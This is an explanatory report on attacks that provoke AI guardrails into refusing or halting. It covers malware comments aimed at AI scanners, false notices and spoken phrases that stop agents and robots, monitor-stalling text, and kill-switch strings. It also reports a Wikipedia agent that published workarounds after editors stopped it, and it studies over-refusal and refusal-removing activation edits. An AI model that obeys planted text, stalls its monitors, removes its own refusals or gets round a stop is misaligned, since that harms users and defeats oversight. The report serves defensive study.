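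Three scans would thus reduce the attacker's chance from 35% to about 4%. But a filter with a fixed threshold will usually give the same text the same score, and then a second or third scan adds nothing. Claude's guardrail blocked JFrog's file in every setting. Repeating the scan therefore works better against persuasion than against provoked refusals. To handle those, a scanner would need a second model with different guardrails.

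Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) suggests that malware involving AI of any kind is still rare in real attacks. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gathered 405 samples and found only 12 of them in records from its customers' computers. Most of the others were demonstrations by researchers, tests by security teams or ordinary malware with the name of an AI product attached. The company's products flagged all 12 using the same methods that catch other malware.

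These figures are reassuring about AI-written malware but provide very little evidence about provoked refusals. The records from customers' computers end in June 2025, the month Check Point found Skynet and a year before Hades. The 12 samples belong to five groups, including a ransomware program partly written with AI and a fake recipe app, and Unit 42 doesn't describe any of them as carrying messages for AI scanners. The search looked for exact copies of the 405 files, so it could have missed close relatives that differed by even a single character. Palo Alto Networks also sells the products that caught the malware, so it has an interest in concluding that existing products are sufficient.

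Every count of this kind, including Talos's, is also limited to malware that somebody has found. If planted text led a scanner to let a file through, and no one looked at that file again, the file would be missing from the sample. A small count of known cases therefore can't by itself show that the technique fails. Still, it isn't reasonable to assume that there are many hidden successes, particularly when the known examples are so easy to notice.

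### Conventional detection and visible text

The usual reply is that a guardrail trigger disables only scanners that use a language model, and most malware detection doesn't use one. Some programs search for byte patterns from known malware, others look for the unusually random data that scrambled code produces, and others run the file in an isolated environment and watch what it does. Socket stresses that these methods still work on the Hades files, and calls the comment "not a magical bypass" but a practical trick against simple systems that consult a language model first.

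The campaign supports this, because it left clues that did not depend on what the comment said. Cohen says that no AI was needed to notice that a package of type definitions ran code on installation, or that it unexpectedly required Bun. Endor Labs had a warning before anyone opened the files, because the attackers uploaded their Python packages with Bun, which Python developers have no reason to use for that.

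Companies added language models because conventional detection methods have weaknesses. Scrambling the code defeats many pattern searches, and Tom's Hardware reports that the Hades malware also erases itself when it detects an isolated test environment. Disabling the AI scanner is more useful to an attacker who has already prepared for the other checks than to one whose file any antivirus program would recognise.

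A message planted to hide malware from an AI system can also help researchers find it. Fetterman points out that the message must always be in plain text for the model to read it, so defenders can read it too. Talos uses this in a free toolkit for finding malware that involves AI. Fetterman (2026) explains in *Introducing CAIRN* that the toolkit has up to 24 search filters, including one for text addressed to AI analysis systems. The toolkit searches information that other services have already extracted from each file, including readable text and records of the file's behaviour, so nobody has to download or run the malware.

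This works well for copied text such as the FRUITSHELL comment, but less well for refusal triggers, which don't have to address the scanner as a message meant to persuade it does. The part of the GuardBreaker comment that Markovic quotes never mentions AI, code or analysis, so a search for messages to AI systems might miss it, and defenders would have to search for dangerous subjects as well. Even this could fail against a more careful attacker. Zhang and colleagues used an automated search to find short strings that looked like gibberish and made Llama Guard 3 block nearly everything. Such a string would also be in plain text, but it would be hard to recognise among thousands of lines of scrambled code. There is no sign so far that malware authors have used such strings.

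Searching for suspicious text also produces false positives. Many legitimate programs now contain instructions for language models, and Cloudflare warns against classifying them as malicious just because their documentation tells an AI what to do. Security tools for testing guardrails also contain text that sets off those guardrails.

Cloudflare's simplest recommendation is to delete comments before giving the code to a model. This would have removed both the Hades text and GuardBreaker with almost no effort. It would not have removed Skynet's message, which was in an ordinary text value inside the program, and a reader of Schneier on Security noted that attackers could also write messages in the names of variables. A scanner can replace those names with neutral ones, as Cloudflare suggests, but it can't remove all the text from a program because it has to find some of it, such as the address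 to which the malware sends stolen passwords.

The people most exposed are probably those who use an AI model as their only check. A developer might paste a package into a chatbot before installing it, get a refusal and dismiss it as another false alarm. Legitimate security work already triggers enough refusals to make that a natural assumption. A large company has other scanners and staff to investigate, but Bianco points out that handing a refused case to a person takes time, which the attacker can use. Even a short delay could matter with a worm like Shai-Hulud, because a single stolen key may be enough to publish the next infected package.

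## Halting AI agents and robots through their safety checks

An AI agent that books travel or fixes software reads web pages, emails and code that anyone could have written, then acts on what it has read. Unlike a chatbot, an agent may be working unattended, so if a guardrail stops it, it can stay stopped until somebody notices. If the guardrail also checks every action, each check is another chance for a false alarm.

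### False warnings

An attacker can stop an agent without mentioning weapons. In *When Safety Becomes an Attack Surface*, Xiao (2026) planted a false notice in 51 simulated tasks, such as reviewing and publishing documents. The notice announced an urgent compliance hold and forbade any action on the item, but it also included a statement that it came from an unverified outside source. The agent should have checked the claim and carried on.

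Xiao counted the tasks that an agent completed without the notice but not with it. These made up 22% of the tasks for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 27% for GPT-5.4 and 10% for Gemini 3 Flash. Xiao then added a prompt telling the agents to look for any sign of risk and to stop if they found one. The rates rose to 65%, 41% and 86%, respectively.

That prompt came close to telling the agents to obey any warning, so the direction of the result is unsurprising. But a careful operator might write a prompt like it, and ordinary testing might not reveal the problem, since Gemini completed 96% of the tasks under both prompts when there was no notice. In one case, DeepSeek's model treated the notice as authoritative even though its output mentioned that the file's own record listed it as approved, with no restrictions.

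A different prompt told agents to check warnings against official records or the content itself, and Xiao labelled each source with how much to trust it. On 15 document tasks with false notices, completion rose from 27% under the cautious prompt to 100% for DeepSeek, from 13% to 100% for Gemini, and from 33% to 73% for GPT-5.4. Forging the label barely helped the attacker, because the agents still checked the approval record. But on publishing tasks, GPT-5.4 improved only from 31% to 38%.

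This approach depends on a reliable record that the attacker can't edit. A robot that hears someone shout a warning may have no such record to check.

### Spoken warnings to robots

In *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, Steinberg and Gal (2026) simulated a home robot controlled by a language model. At each decision, the model received a generated picture of the room, the conversation so far, a task such as fetching a baby's bottle, and a transcript of the microphone's audio. It then chose one of 25 actions, including stopping.

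The attacker could only add a phrase of one to five tokens to the transcript. The 15 phrases, in English and Chinese, were either orders to stop or reports of hazards such as smoke. The attacker did not need to optimise the phrases or have access to the model, and could play them through a cheap speaker hidden in the room.

Steinberg and Gal tested four models with seven system prompts. One prompt was written to make the model trust the audio, and the other six were written to defend against false warnings. The table shows how often one of the five most effective phrases stopped the robot outright. The last column also counts unnecessary alerts to people and turns spent acknowledging the message, averaged over the four models.

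| Instruction about audio | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5 Nano | InternVL3.5 | Qwen3-VL | Any disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust it (no defence) | 71% | 70% | 45% | 84% | 72% |
| Obey only the registered operator's voice | 39% | 41% | 57% | 94% | 70% |
| Check it against the camera | 13% | 10% | 71% | 28% | 50% |
| Be cautious and alert the operator, but don't stop | 12% | 8% | 32% | 45% | 53% |
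| Reason through four checks first | 12% | 14% | 34% | 28% | 42% |
| Ignore it as unreliable | 5% | 2% | 30% | 10% | 41% |
| Wait for three consistent signals in five seconds | 0% | 0.4% | 30% | 6% | 41% |

The voice rule had little effect because the model receives a transcript and can't recognise a voice from text. The camera rule made InternVL3.5 easier to stop. The last rule looks best because a single phrase can't satisfy it, which keeps the rate low, but an attacker with a speaker could play three phrases.

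When told to ignore audio, Qwen3-VL produced a disruptive response in 98% of trials, usually by acknowledging the warning and saying it would continue. That wastes a turn, but Steinberg and Gal attribute only 31.5 of the 98 percentage points to the attack, which implies that Qwen3-VL responded this way about two-thirds of the time without an attack. Some of the other responses counted as disruptive are arguably correct, since a household would probably want its robot to tell someone about a reported gas leak.

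The instruction to ignore audio also made the robot miss most real hazards. All four models responded to fewer than 7% of them, and GPT-5 Nano responded to 0.6%. This trade-off is hard to avoid with a prompt because a true warning and a false one can use the same words, so the model needs other evidence to tell them apart. Across all models and prompts, reports of a spill, which the camera could check, stopped the robot in 2% of trials, compared with 11% for reports of an overheating motor, which it couldn't check.

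Those low rates are also a reason not to rely on a language model for safety. In the same trials, a report of a small child approaching stopped the robot only 2% of the time.

The three deployment modes differed in how the operator's instructions reached the model. Across all phrases and prompts, the robot stopped in 7–12% of trials, depending on the model, when the operator's speech and background speech shared one transcript. It stopped in 5–14% when the transcript labelled speakers as verified or unknown. The labels made InternVL3.5 considerably harder to stop but made Gemini and Qwen3-VL slightly easier to stop. When the operator typed instructions instead, the robot stopped in 2–4% of trials.

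An attacker can stop the models more often by playing different warnings than by repeating one. Three different phrases stopped Gemini 98% of the time, compared with 80% for one phrase played three times. The rates were 96% and 59% for GPT-5 Nano, 90% and 43% for Qwen3-VL, and 79% and 29% for InternVL3.5. Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of an emergency, which would be sensible if the warnings came from more than one speaker. They say variety is two to four times as effective as repetition, but the ratios in their results range from about 1 to 2.7.

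Safety training may not cause the problem. Steinberg and Gal also tested a version of Qwen3-VL with its trained refusals removed. It stopped in 14.5% of trials, compared with 13.8% for the original. At least in this model, the attack seems to rely on a general tendency to follow instructions.

The study used no physical robot. Steinberg and Gal acknowledge that anyone close enough to hide a speaker could also unplug the robot or block its path. They worry more about a compromised speech-to-text service that supplies a whole fleet. That would affect many robots at once, but an attacker who controlled the service could presumably also rewrite the operator's commands.

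A robot that stalls or acts late can drop its load or collide with something, according to *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (2026). The survey also describes FreezeVLA, an attack that uses a single altered image to make a robot's model ignore later instructions. The attack froze three models 76% of the time on average. Unlike the spoken phrases, the image has to be optimised by computer.

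### Stalling the monitor

The robot attack causes a wrong decision, whereas Zhou and colleagues tried to keep the monitor from reaching any decision. They planted text that resembled a much longer version of the monitor's own risk analysis, so the monitor treated it as part of its task and kept processing it.

In one example, a text of about 800 characters led a monitor to write more than 50,000 characters of analysis. Older attacks, which planted puzzles and other distractions, lengthened the analysis by at most 20% in a comparison on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Monitors tend to check a puzzle for danger without trying to solve it, but answering a list of safety questions looks like part of their task.

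Zhou and colleagues developed the texts on one small open monitor, using an automated search that kept whatever produced the longest analysis. The increase of 13 to 63 times, relative to harmless text of similar length, covers eight models. These include the monitor used for the search, although Zhou and colleagues describe all eight as additional. The texts therefore transferred to seven other models, including Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, some of which are now old.

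They then attacked working agents. When they planted the text in a coding project's README file, the introductory document that agents often read first, the agent used 26 times as many reasoning tokens on average. They estimate that the safety checks in one task could take an hour instead of about two minutes. The file stays in the project, so it would also slow down the next developer's agent.

The longest delay came in a system where several agents pass messages to each other and a monitor checks each message. One check took over 12 minutes, 148 times the normal delay. Text planted in messages between agents caused an average delay of 8 times normal.

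When agents share a monitor, an attacker can delay even those that never read the planted text. In one setup, a supervisor gave work to four agents that had to take turns using the same monitor. When one agent read the planted text, the others waited about two minutes, and the system's total output fell by 23%.

The obvious remedy is to limit the tokens or seconds a check may use, but when a check reaches the limit, the software must either allow the action (fail open) or block it (fail closed). Zhou and colleagues tried both with a web agent on ten shopping tasks, limiting each check to 30 seconds.

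| Condition | Tasks completed | Checks that ran out of time |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
| Attack, action allowed at the limit | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, action blocked at the limit | 3 of 10 | 34 |

With only ten tasks, the differences in completion could easily be due to chance, but the timeouts are more informative. When the software allowed actions whose checks timed out, ten checks did so, and the agent went through a checkout and submitted a payment. When the software blocked such actions, 34 of the agent's 55 actions failed. A time limit is still worth having because it caps the cost and shortens the queue for other agents.

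Other remedies did no better. A widely used injection detector gave the planted texts a score close to zero, since they read like ordinary safety documents. Zhou and colleagues also argue that more capable monitors are more vulnerable because they follow the planted structure more faithfully. Their evidence is mixed. In the shopping test, the attack slowed GPT-4o-mini by a factor of 28 but DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, by a factor of only 7.

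### Turning unwanted agents away

Defenders can use the same weakness against unwanted agents. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes Mantis, which lures an AI hacking agent to a decoy and plants instructions there that send it through an endless set of fake folders. Mantis can also lead the agent to compromise its owner's computer. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) counts this as hacking back, and so not generally usable. It also notes that developers increasingly train models to resist planted instructions, which makes such defences less reliable.

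Lee, Kim and Park (2025), in *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, studied text that a website owner could add to a page as a "kill switch" for malicious agents. They have since revised the study to cover newer models. Their test has 550 harmful prompts for web agents, with tasks such as collecting personal data and scanning sites for weaknesses. Each agent encountered the added text on the second page it visited.

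The study compared four kinds of text: a direct order to stop, a legal notice citing computer misuse laws, a string of optimised gibberish, and a hidden passage called AutoGuard. AutoGuard came from an automated search for text that would make the model conclude that its own task was illegitimate. Among agents that read the text, AutoGuard stopped 47% on average, the direct order 46%, the legal notice 23% and the gibberish 4%. AutoGuard's best result was 98%, against a version of Grok 4.3 that read pages as both text and images.

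A kill switch also must not stop legitimate agents, so Lee and colleagues tested the same texts on agents doing 250 harmless tasks. The table shows the results for GPT-5.2.

| Text on the page | Malicious runs stopped on reading it | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 79% |
| Direct order to stop | 53% | 0.8% |
| AutoGuard | 50% | 22% |
| Legal notice | 32% | 1.6% |
| Optimised gibberish | 6% | 48% |

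The middle column understates the effect on malicious agents, because GPT-5.2 often refused the harmful task before it reached the planted text. Those refusals also make the kill switch less useful, since GPT-5.2 completed only 38% of the harmful tasks even without planted text. A site that used the direct order would halt nearly every honest visitor's agent to stop a minority of malicious ones that the model wouldn't have stopped on its own.

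The case is stronger for a model such as Grok 4.3, which completed 93% of the malicious runs without the planted text and often obeyed the text when it was present. It is weaker for Gemma 4, which completed 99.5% of the runs and rarely obeyed the text.

Malicious operators can also prepare by telling their agents to disregard such text. When Lee and colleagues did this in a system prompt, AutoGuard's success rate fell to 16%. Honest users have no reason to add that prompt, so their agents would remain easy to stop. AutoGuard still stopped an "uncensored" model, one altered to remove its safety training, 39% of the time, although the legal notice almost never did. As with the altered Qwen3-VL in the robot study, removing refusals didn't remove the tendency to obey an instruction to stop.

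All these rates assume that the agent reads the planted text. Some agents would never open the page or would discard the text, so the rates on real websites would be lower.

### A test string as a kill switch

Anthropic accidentally supplied a more dependable kill switch. An older version of its developer guide, *Handle streaming refusals*, included a test string that let developers deliberately trigger a refusal from Claude. Website owners realised that they could use it too.

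In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding the string to every page of a personal blog in response to a flood of AI-written spam. When someone asked Claude about one of the pages, a safety filter paused the chat. The effect could take days to appear, because Claude often used a stored copy of a page instead of fetching the latest one. Aphyr showed that the string stopped a reader from using Claude to learn about the blog, but not that it stopped spammers.

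The string did stop at least one unwanted agent. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* describes an agent built with Claude that had been adding articles to Wikipedia, despite a rule against using AI to write new articles from scratch. An editor posted the string, and the agent stopped. Another editor then blocked its account. Wikipedia adopted a broader ban on AI-written article text on 20 March 2026, according to Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook*.

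*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on the agent's own website, describes the incident from the agent's side. The string was on the agent's talk page, where editors leave messages for each other. The agent's software fetched that page on a schedule, and each fetch ended the session. The attack worked only temporarily, and Malwarebytes reports that the agent identified the cause and published ways around it on a social network for AI agents.

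The string itself no longer works. Frichette reports that Anthropic had disabled it by May 2026, and Anthropic's current guide doesn't include it.

### Who should be able to stop an agent

A planted trigger lets anyone who can write where an agent reads stop that agent, whether or not they have the right to. The Wikipedia editor was enforcing the site's rules, but anyone with an account can edit a talk page, so a vandal could have used the same string. Frichette points out that a customer could put the string into their own session to disable an automated compliance check. Olejnik adds in *Hard-stopping AI agent pipelines with prompt-level kill switches* that an AI auditor stopped this way collects no evidence, and the record of the stop can look like a normal completion.

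Website owners have a good case for keeping agents off their sites, but a weaker one for interrupting the agents' other work. An ordinary block affects only the visit, while the test string could also stop work unrelated to the site. Anthropic offers a more proportionate option by letting site owners block or limit the robots it uses to collect data and fetch pages for users. That probably wouldn't have stopped the Wikipedia agent, which ran on separate software called OpenClaw, but blocking the agent's account did.

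Lee and colleagues would prefer an authenticated channel for sites to state rules that agents must follow. This could work well for honest agents, whose developers have reasons to cooperate. But the operator of a malicious agent could build it to ignore the channel, so sites would still need passwords, account blocks and limits on how fast a visitor can act.

Planted text is easiest to justify inside a decoy that legitimate users have no reason to open, since few of their agents will read it. Lee and colleagues also suggest limiting it to sensitive pages, such as those for payments or bulk downloads. Agents that are only browsing could then continue, but stopping a legitimate user's agent halfway through a payment may cause the user more trouble than stopping it on the home page.

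Anyone in danger from a robot should be able to stop it, whoever owns it. Steinberg and Gal recommend checking the speaker's voice before the transcript reaches the model. If the robot then obeyed only registered voices, it would ignore a visitor whose hand was caught in it. A physical emergency button avoids this problem because anyone in the room can press it, and an attacker who can only insert words into the transcript has no way to trigger it.

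## Training models and filters to refuse less often by mistake

Many provoked refusals work because a guardrail reacts to alarming words, regardless of who wrote them or what the user wants. Developers have tried several ways to make guardrails respond to intent and context instead. Suppose a nurse thinks a prescribed dose is too high and asks an AI assistant how much of the drug would kill an adult. She needs a quick answer, but someone planning a poisoning could type the same words.

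### Safe prompts that look unsafe

The most direct method is to train a model on harmless questions that sound dangerous, each paired with a helpful answer. For *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 16,000 such questions on 44 sensitive subjects. One language model wrote each question using people, places and objects from real harmful prompts. A second model judged whether the question was really unsafe, and the first used this feedback to make its next attempt look more dangerous. Four other models then tried to answer. A question stayed in the set only if at least one of them refused it and a final check found it harmless.

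The answers in the training data acknowledge that the question has safe and unsafe readings, answer the safe one in full, and urge caution about the other. The nurse would get information about overdoses, then advice to check with a pharmacist or explain the situation.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues trained five small models on 12,000 general examples plus 1,300 from FalseReject, and compared them with versions trained only on general examples. The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B. "Answered" includes partial answers. The OR-Bench questions come from an especially hard subset, and the harmful requests come from StrongREJECT.

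| Training examples | FalseReject questions answered | OR-Bench questions answered | Harmful requests handled safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | 57% | 45% | 99.4% |
| General, plus FalseReject | 99% | 65% | 99.7% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 97% | 98% | 38% |
| Step-by-step reasoning, plus FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Without reasoning, the gain on OR-Bench was about half the gain on FalseReject's own test questions, so some of the improvement probably comes from familiarity with the style of FalseReject's questions.

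The scoring also makes the method look better than it is, because a cautious partial answer counts as a success on both harmless and harmful questions. A model that gave every question the same two-part answer could score 100% in every column without being able to tell the nurse from the poisoner. That might still be good enough, provided the answer contains only what is safe to tell both of them.

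Developers can retrain separate filters in much the same way, as Li and Liu did with InjecGuard and Anthropic did with its biology classifier.

### Reasoning before answering

A model can also think about a request before deciding whether to refuse. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) explains how OpenAI taught its o1 and o3 models to do this. The company gave a model each question with the relevant safety policy and told it to consult the policy before answering. It then trained the model on the resulting reasoning and answer, with the policy removed from the question, so that the model learned to recall the policy by itself.

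Given the nurse's question, such a model might reason that hospital staff often ask about toxic doses and that she mentioned a prescription. If she hadn't mentioned one, it could ask why she wanted to know.

The evidence that reasoning reduces over-refusal is mixed. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested 29 models, all now old, on the FalseReject questions. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, complied most often, at 87.5%. But o1 and QwQ, which are also reasoning models, complied much less often than the average model without reasoning. Reasoning also doesn't make a model safe by itself. In the table above, the model trained on reasoning examples alone rarely refused a harmless question, but it handled only 38% of the harmful ones safely.

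A reasoning model can also give too much weight to phrasing. Yuan and colleagues gave o3 two requests for the same electrical details about igniting fireworks material from a distance. It fully answered the one that read like an engineering problem and refused the blunter one. Its reasoning followed the policy, which required it to judge intent, but the wording was weak evidence of intent.

### Editing activations

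Anyone who runs a model can reduce refusals without retraining it by changing its activations as it answers. The simplest edit subtracts the refusal direction *r* that Arditi and colleagues described:

$$h' = h - \lambda r.$$

Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer and λ sets the strength of the edit. *Palette* (2026), which proposes a way to relax refusals for authorised users, notes that this edit makes a model comply with harmful instructions as well as harmless ones.

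A more selective edit applies only when the request seems harmless:

$$h' = h - \lambda\, g(h)\, r,$$

where *g(h)* is 1 if the activations look harmless and 0 if they don't. Zhang, Xu and colleagues mention one method, SCANS, that adjusts its edits according to a safety classification, and another that removes only the signal specific to false refusals. *AlphaSteer* (2025) approaches the problem from the other side, adding the refusal direction for harmful requests while trying to leave harmless ones alone.

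Bosco and Srinivasan found that the direction that best detects harm differs from the one that controls refusals, which makes selective editing plausible. But the edit can only be as good as its detector, and theirs did noticeably worse on a category of prompts it hadn't been trained on. In the nurse's case, the only evidence available to the detector might be a question about a lethal dose.

*Steering to Say No* (2026) reports that activation editing consistently led to little over-refusal in models that accept images. However, the goal was to keep a model to assigned subjects, which is easier than recognizing harmful requests because a question's subject is usually clear, but the person's reason for asking often isn't.

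*ALTSTEER* (2026) leaves the decision to refuse unchanged and steers the reply towards an explanation and safer alternatives. This could make each mistaken refusal less harmful, but it wouldn't reduce the number of them.

### Judging the answer instead of the request

OpenAI introduced "safe completions" with GPT-5 in August 2025. The method trains a model to give the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy, whatever the request sounds like. Yuan and colleagues describe how a pair of scoring models gives each practice answer a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1. The reward is their product:

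$$R = h \times s.$$

The table applies this to the nurse's question, with invented scores.

| Reply | Safety | Helpfulness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details that a poisoner could follow | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Flat refusal | 1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Maximum recommended dose, signs of overdose and whom to call | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The best reply lets her check the prescription without giving the number she asked for. It also gives a poisoner little that isn't on the leaflet in the box. If she had said she wanted to kill a patient, OpenAI's policy would have the model refuse even general information it would normally provide.

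To test the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. They gave both versions about 9,000 prompts on sensitive subjects from real ChatGPT use. The version trained on safe completions gave unsafe answers less often on ambiguous requests. The two versions were about equally safe overall on clearly benign and clearly malicious requests, though the safe-completion version did slightly worse on malicious requests about illegal activity.

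With safe completions, helpfulness rose by more than a point on a four-point scale for malicious requests, but only slightly for benign and ambiguous ones. A flat refusal scores 1 on this scale, so the large gain for malicious requests mostly reflects better refusals. Mistaken refusals affect benign and ambiguous requests, where the gain was small. The results are therefore stronger evidence that safe completions make refusals more useful than that they reduce mistaken refusals.

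People who compared the two versions' answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity also preferred the safe-completion version. They found its answer more helpful 53% of the time and the other version's more helpful 30% of the time. They rated 90% of its answers safe, compared with 87% of the other version's.

When the new training failed, the unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. Among unsafe answers to biology prompts, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5's as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 was also a newer and more capable model, so the training may not explain the whole difference.

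Safe-completion training hasn't ended over-refusal at OpenAI. GPT-5.5, a later model, refused more than half of the benign protein-design tasks in RefusalBench, although some of those refusals may have come from separate filters, which this training doesn't change.

### OpenAI's October 2026 Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the latest revision, from 29 October 2026, as a move towards good judgment in situations that instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action. A new subsection explains how models should use earlier conversations and other context to judge what people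 want.

The revision doesn't seem to change much about what the models should refuse. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the absolute prohibitions unchanged. He reports that the model should ask for clarification where needed or offer a safer alternative. A model following this guidance would ask the nurse about the prescription before considering a refusal.

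He also notes that the Spec now lists manipulation by third parties as a separate source of risk. That should encourage OpenAI to train its models to separate a user's request from text planted by someone else. But the Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company admits that its models "do not yet fully reflect" it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

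### Accidental and provoked refusals

Neither Zhang, Xu and colleagues nor Yuan and colleagues tested whether a model that rarely refuses by mistake is also hard to deliberately provoke into refusing, and other experiments provide little evidence.

Xiao's experiment with false compliance notices measured something close to the rates of both provoked and accidental refusals. A more cautious prompt made Gemini 3 Flash far easier to stop with a planted notice, but didn't change how many tasks it completed without one. The two rates moved in opposite directions when Zhang and colleagues tried two jailbreak defences on Llama Guard. Provoked refusals fell, but ordinary false positives became a problem. Neither experiment used a method designed to reduce over-refusal, so such methods might still help against attackers.

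New benchmarks still don't measure whether an attacker can cause a model to refuse. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (1 December 2026) introduces an index that rewards models for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, but its adversarial test only checks whether an attacker can get past a refusal. In principle, a model could score highest on the index and still refuse whenever it read a planted comment about weapons.

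The rate of mistaken refusals on ordinary prompts differs from an attacker's success rate partly because ordinary prompts are a sample, while an attacker searches for the worst case. Suppose each version of a planted text has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a refusal. An attacker who tries 5,000 versions, about as many as it took to find gibberish blocker documents, has a 99.3% chance of finding one that works. If better training cuts the chance per version to 0.01%, the same search has a 39% chance of success, but trying ten times as many versions brings it back to 99.3%. Real searches are usually more efficient because they build on versions that come close to working.

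FalseReject shows how much searching for questions that models refuse can raise refusal rates. On average, eight older models refused between 6% and 20% of the prompts in four earlier over-refusal benchmarks, but 41% of the FalseReject test questions, which were kept only if at least one of four screening models refused them. Claude 3.5 Haiku wasn't one of the screening models, yet its refusal rate rose from 23% on OR-Bench to 84% on FalseReject. The search was also limited to harmless questions, and an attacker's search wouldn't have to be.

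Accidental and provoked refusals also involve different mistakes. Training on FalseReject teaches a model to recognize harmless questions that look harmful. A comment like the one in the Hades spyware contains a request that really is harmful but doesn't come from the user, and this training doesn't teach a model to work out whose request it is reading.

Suppose the nurse's assistant also reads the patient's file, and someone has added a request for help with a weapon to that file. Training on safe prompts that look unsafe wouldn't cover this case. A model that reasons before answering could infer that the nurse didn't write the request. With a selective activation edit, the model would probably still refuse, because the input does contain a harmful request. Safe completions seem best suited to this case, since an answer about a prescription gives no help with weapons.

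The attacker could adapt by planting a false notice that people have died after hospital assistants gave out dose limits for this drug. This makes the helpful answer look dangerous, so a model trained to judge its answers may withhold it. TabooRAG relies on this kind of claim, and it kept GPT-5.2 from answering most questions, whereas planted harmful requests rarely did. If OpenAI trained GPT-5.2 on safe completions, as it did GPT-5, that training didn't prevent these refusals.

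Safe completions could also make a successful attack harder to notice. A model that avoids flat refusals might give the nurse general advice about drug safety, which looks more like an answer than an error message would.

### Whether fewer refusals help jailbreakers

A guardrail that learns to give less weight to alarming text may become easier to get past. In *PsychoSafe*, for example, the retrained Qwen model refused fewer safe prompts than the original, but also far fewer unsafe ones. Subtracting the refusal direction from every activation has a similar effect. Attackers can also exploit a model's attention to context by giving it false context, as when a poisoner claims to be a nurse.

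Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran four jailbreak methods on three of their small models, using 200 harmful prompts. Training on FalseReject lowered the success rate in all 11 comparisons they report. For Qwen2.5-7B, the success rate of an automated search for text to add to the prompt fell from 51.5% to 45.5%, and that of an attack that writes the start of the model's answer fell from 33.5% to 27.5%. Some of the other differences amounted to a single prompt. The strongest attack still succeeded at least 79% of the time on every model, so the experiment shows that the training didn't weaken models that were already easy to jailbreak, but it doesn't test a well-defended model, which has more room to get worse.

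InjecGuard provides similar evidence for filters, since its corrective training cut false positives without making it miss more attacks. Golchin and Wetter's work gives a general reason to expect such results. They found that models answered most harmful requests once the alarming words were removed, so a guardrail that relies on those words gives little protection against anyone who rewrites a request.

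How much attackers gain when a guardrail refuses less often depends on what it learns to ignore. If it simply ignores the word "lethal", a poisoner benefits as much as a nurse. A jailbreaker gains much less if the guardrail ignores requests in documents that the user didn't write, provided the model doesn't carry those requests out. The guardrail can also rely on context that is hard to fake, unlike a user's claim to be a nurse. For example, a hospital can require staff to log in and use the system prompt to tell the model who is asking.

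## What a system should do when a guardrail fires

Better training can make provoked refusals rarer, but probably can't eliminate them. The software around a model should therefore expect refusals and have a planned response, as it would for a timeout or a lost connection.

### Pass, block or escalate

In an invented example, a company uses a language model to scan 100,000 software packages, and the model refuses to analyse 70 of them. Twenty of the refused packages are malicious and 50 are harmless. The company can pass the refused packages (fail-open), block them (fail-closed) or escalate them to a person.

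| Policy | Malicious packages let through | Harmless packages blocked | Reviews by a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Block | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Escalate | 0 | 0 | 70 |

The last row assumes that the reviewers make no mistakes. If a missed malicious package costs the company $10,000, a wrongly blocked package $500 and a review $50, then passing costs $200,000, blocking costs $25,000 and escalating costs $3,500. Escalating is by far the cheapest because there are so few refusals.

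An attacker can change that by uploading 5,000 harmless packages that contain trigger text. The queue grows to 5,070 packages, and reviewing them all costs $253,500, more than passing everything would cost. A team that reviews 100 packages a day would need 51 days. If it picked packages at random, it would probably find none of the 20 malicious ones on the first day.

The company also has to decide whether developers can install a package while it waits for review. If they can, escalating the package has the same effect as passing it until a reviewer gets to it; otherwise, it has the same effect as blocking it. In this example, holding the packages is better because nobody needed the 5,000 decoys, so blocking still costs only $25,000 after the flood. The company could review refused packages while the queue is short and block them without review once the queue exceeds a set length.

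But if the system blocks packages instead, an attacker can get another developer's package blocked by adding trigger text to it, perhaps through a small contribution to its documentation. This would be especially harmful if the package contained an urgent security fix.

Some measures make flooding harder without changing the policy. Reviewers can group packages that contain the same planted text and judge them together. The company can also rank the queue by other warning signs, so that reviewers first see packages that run code on installation. An attacker can vary the text and imitate the warning signs, but this takes more work than uploading 5,000 copies.

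### Handling the refusal

Cohen recommends putting a suspicious file inside a marked block and telling the model that everything in the block is material to analyse, not a request. The software should generate a new random marker for each file, or an attacker could imitate the end of the block. Google Cloud advises security teams to treat even the codebase they are checking for vulnerabilities as untrusted input. That makes sense because most companies' code includes outside libraries and contributions.

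Marking the text doesn't help if a separate classifier scores the whole input regardless.

Cohen advises treating a refusal as a null result, so a scanner also needs a "no verdict" option alongside "malicious" and "clean". It should record "clean" only if the model explicitly returns that verdict in the expected format. A scanner that passes everything unless the response contains the word "malicious" would treat an empty response as clean. In attack tests by the security company Reco, Claude Fable 5 returned an empty response 61% of the time, compared with 1% for Claude Opus 4.8, whose refusals usually included an explanation.

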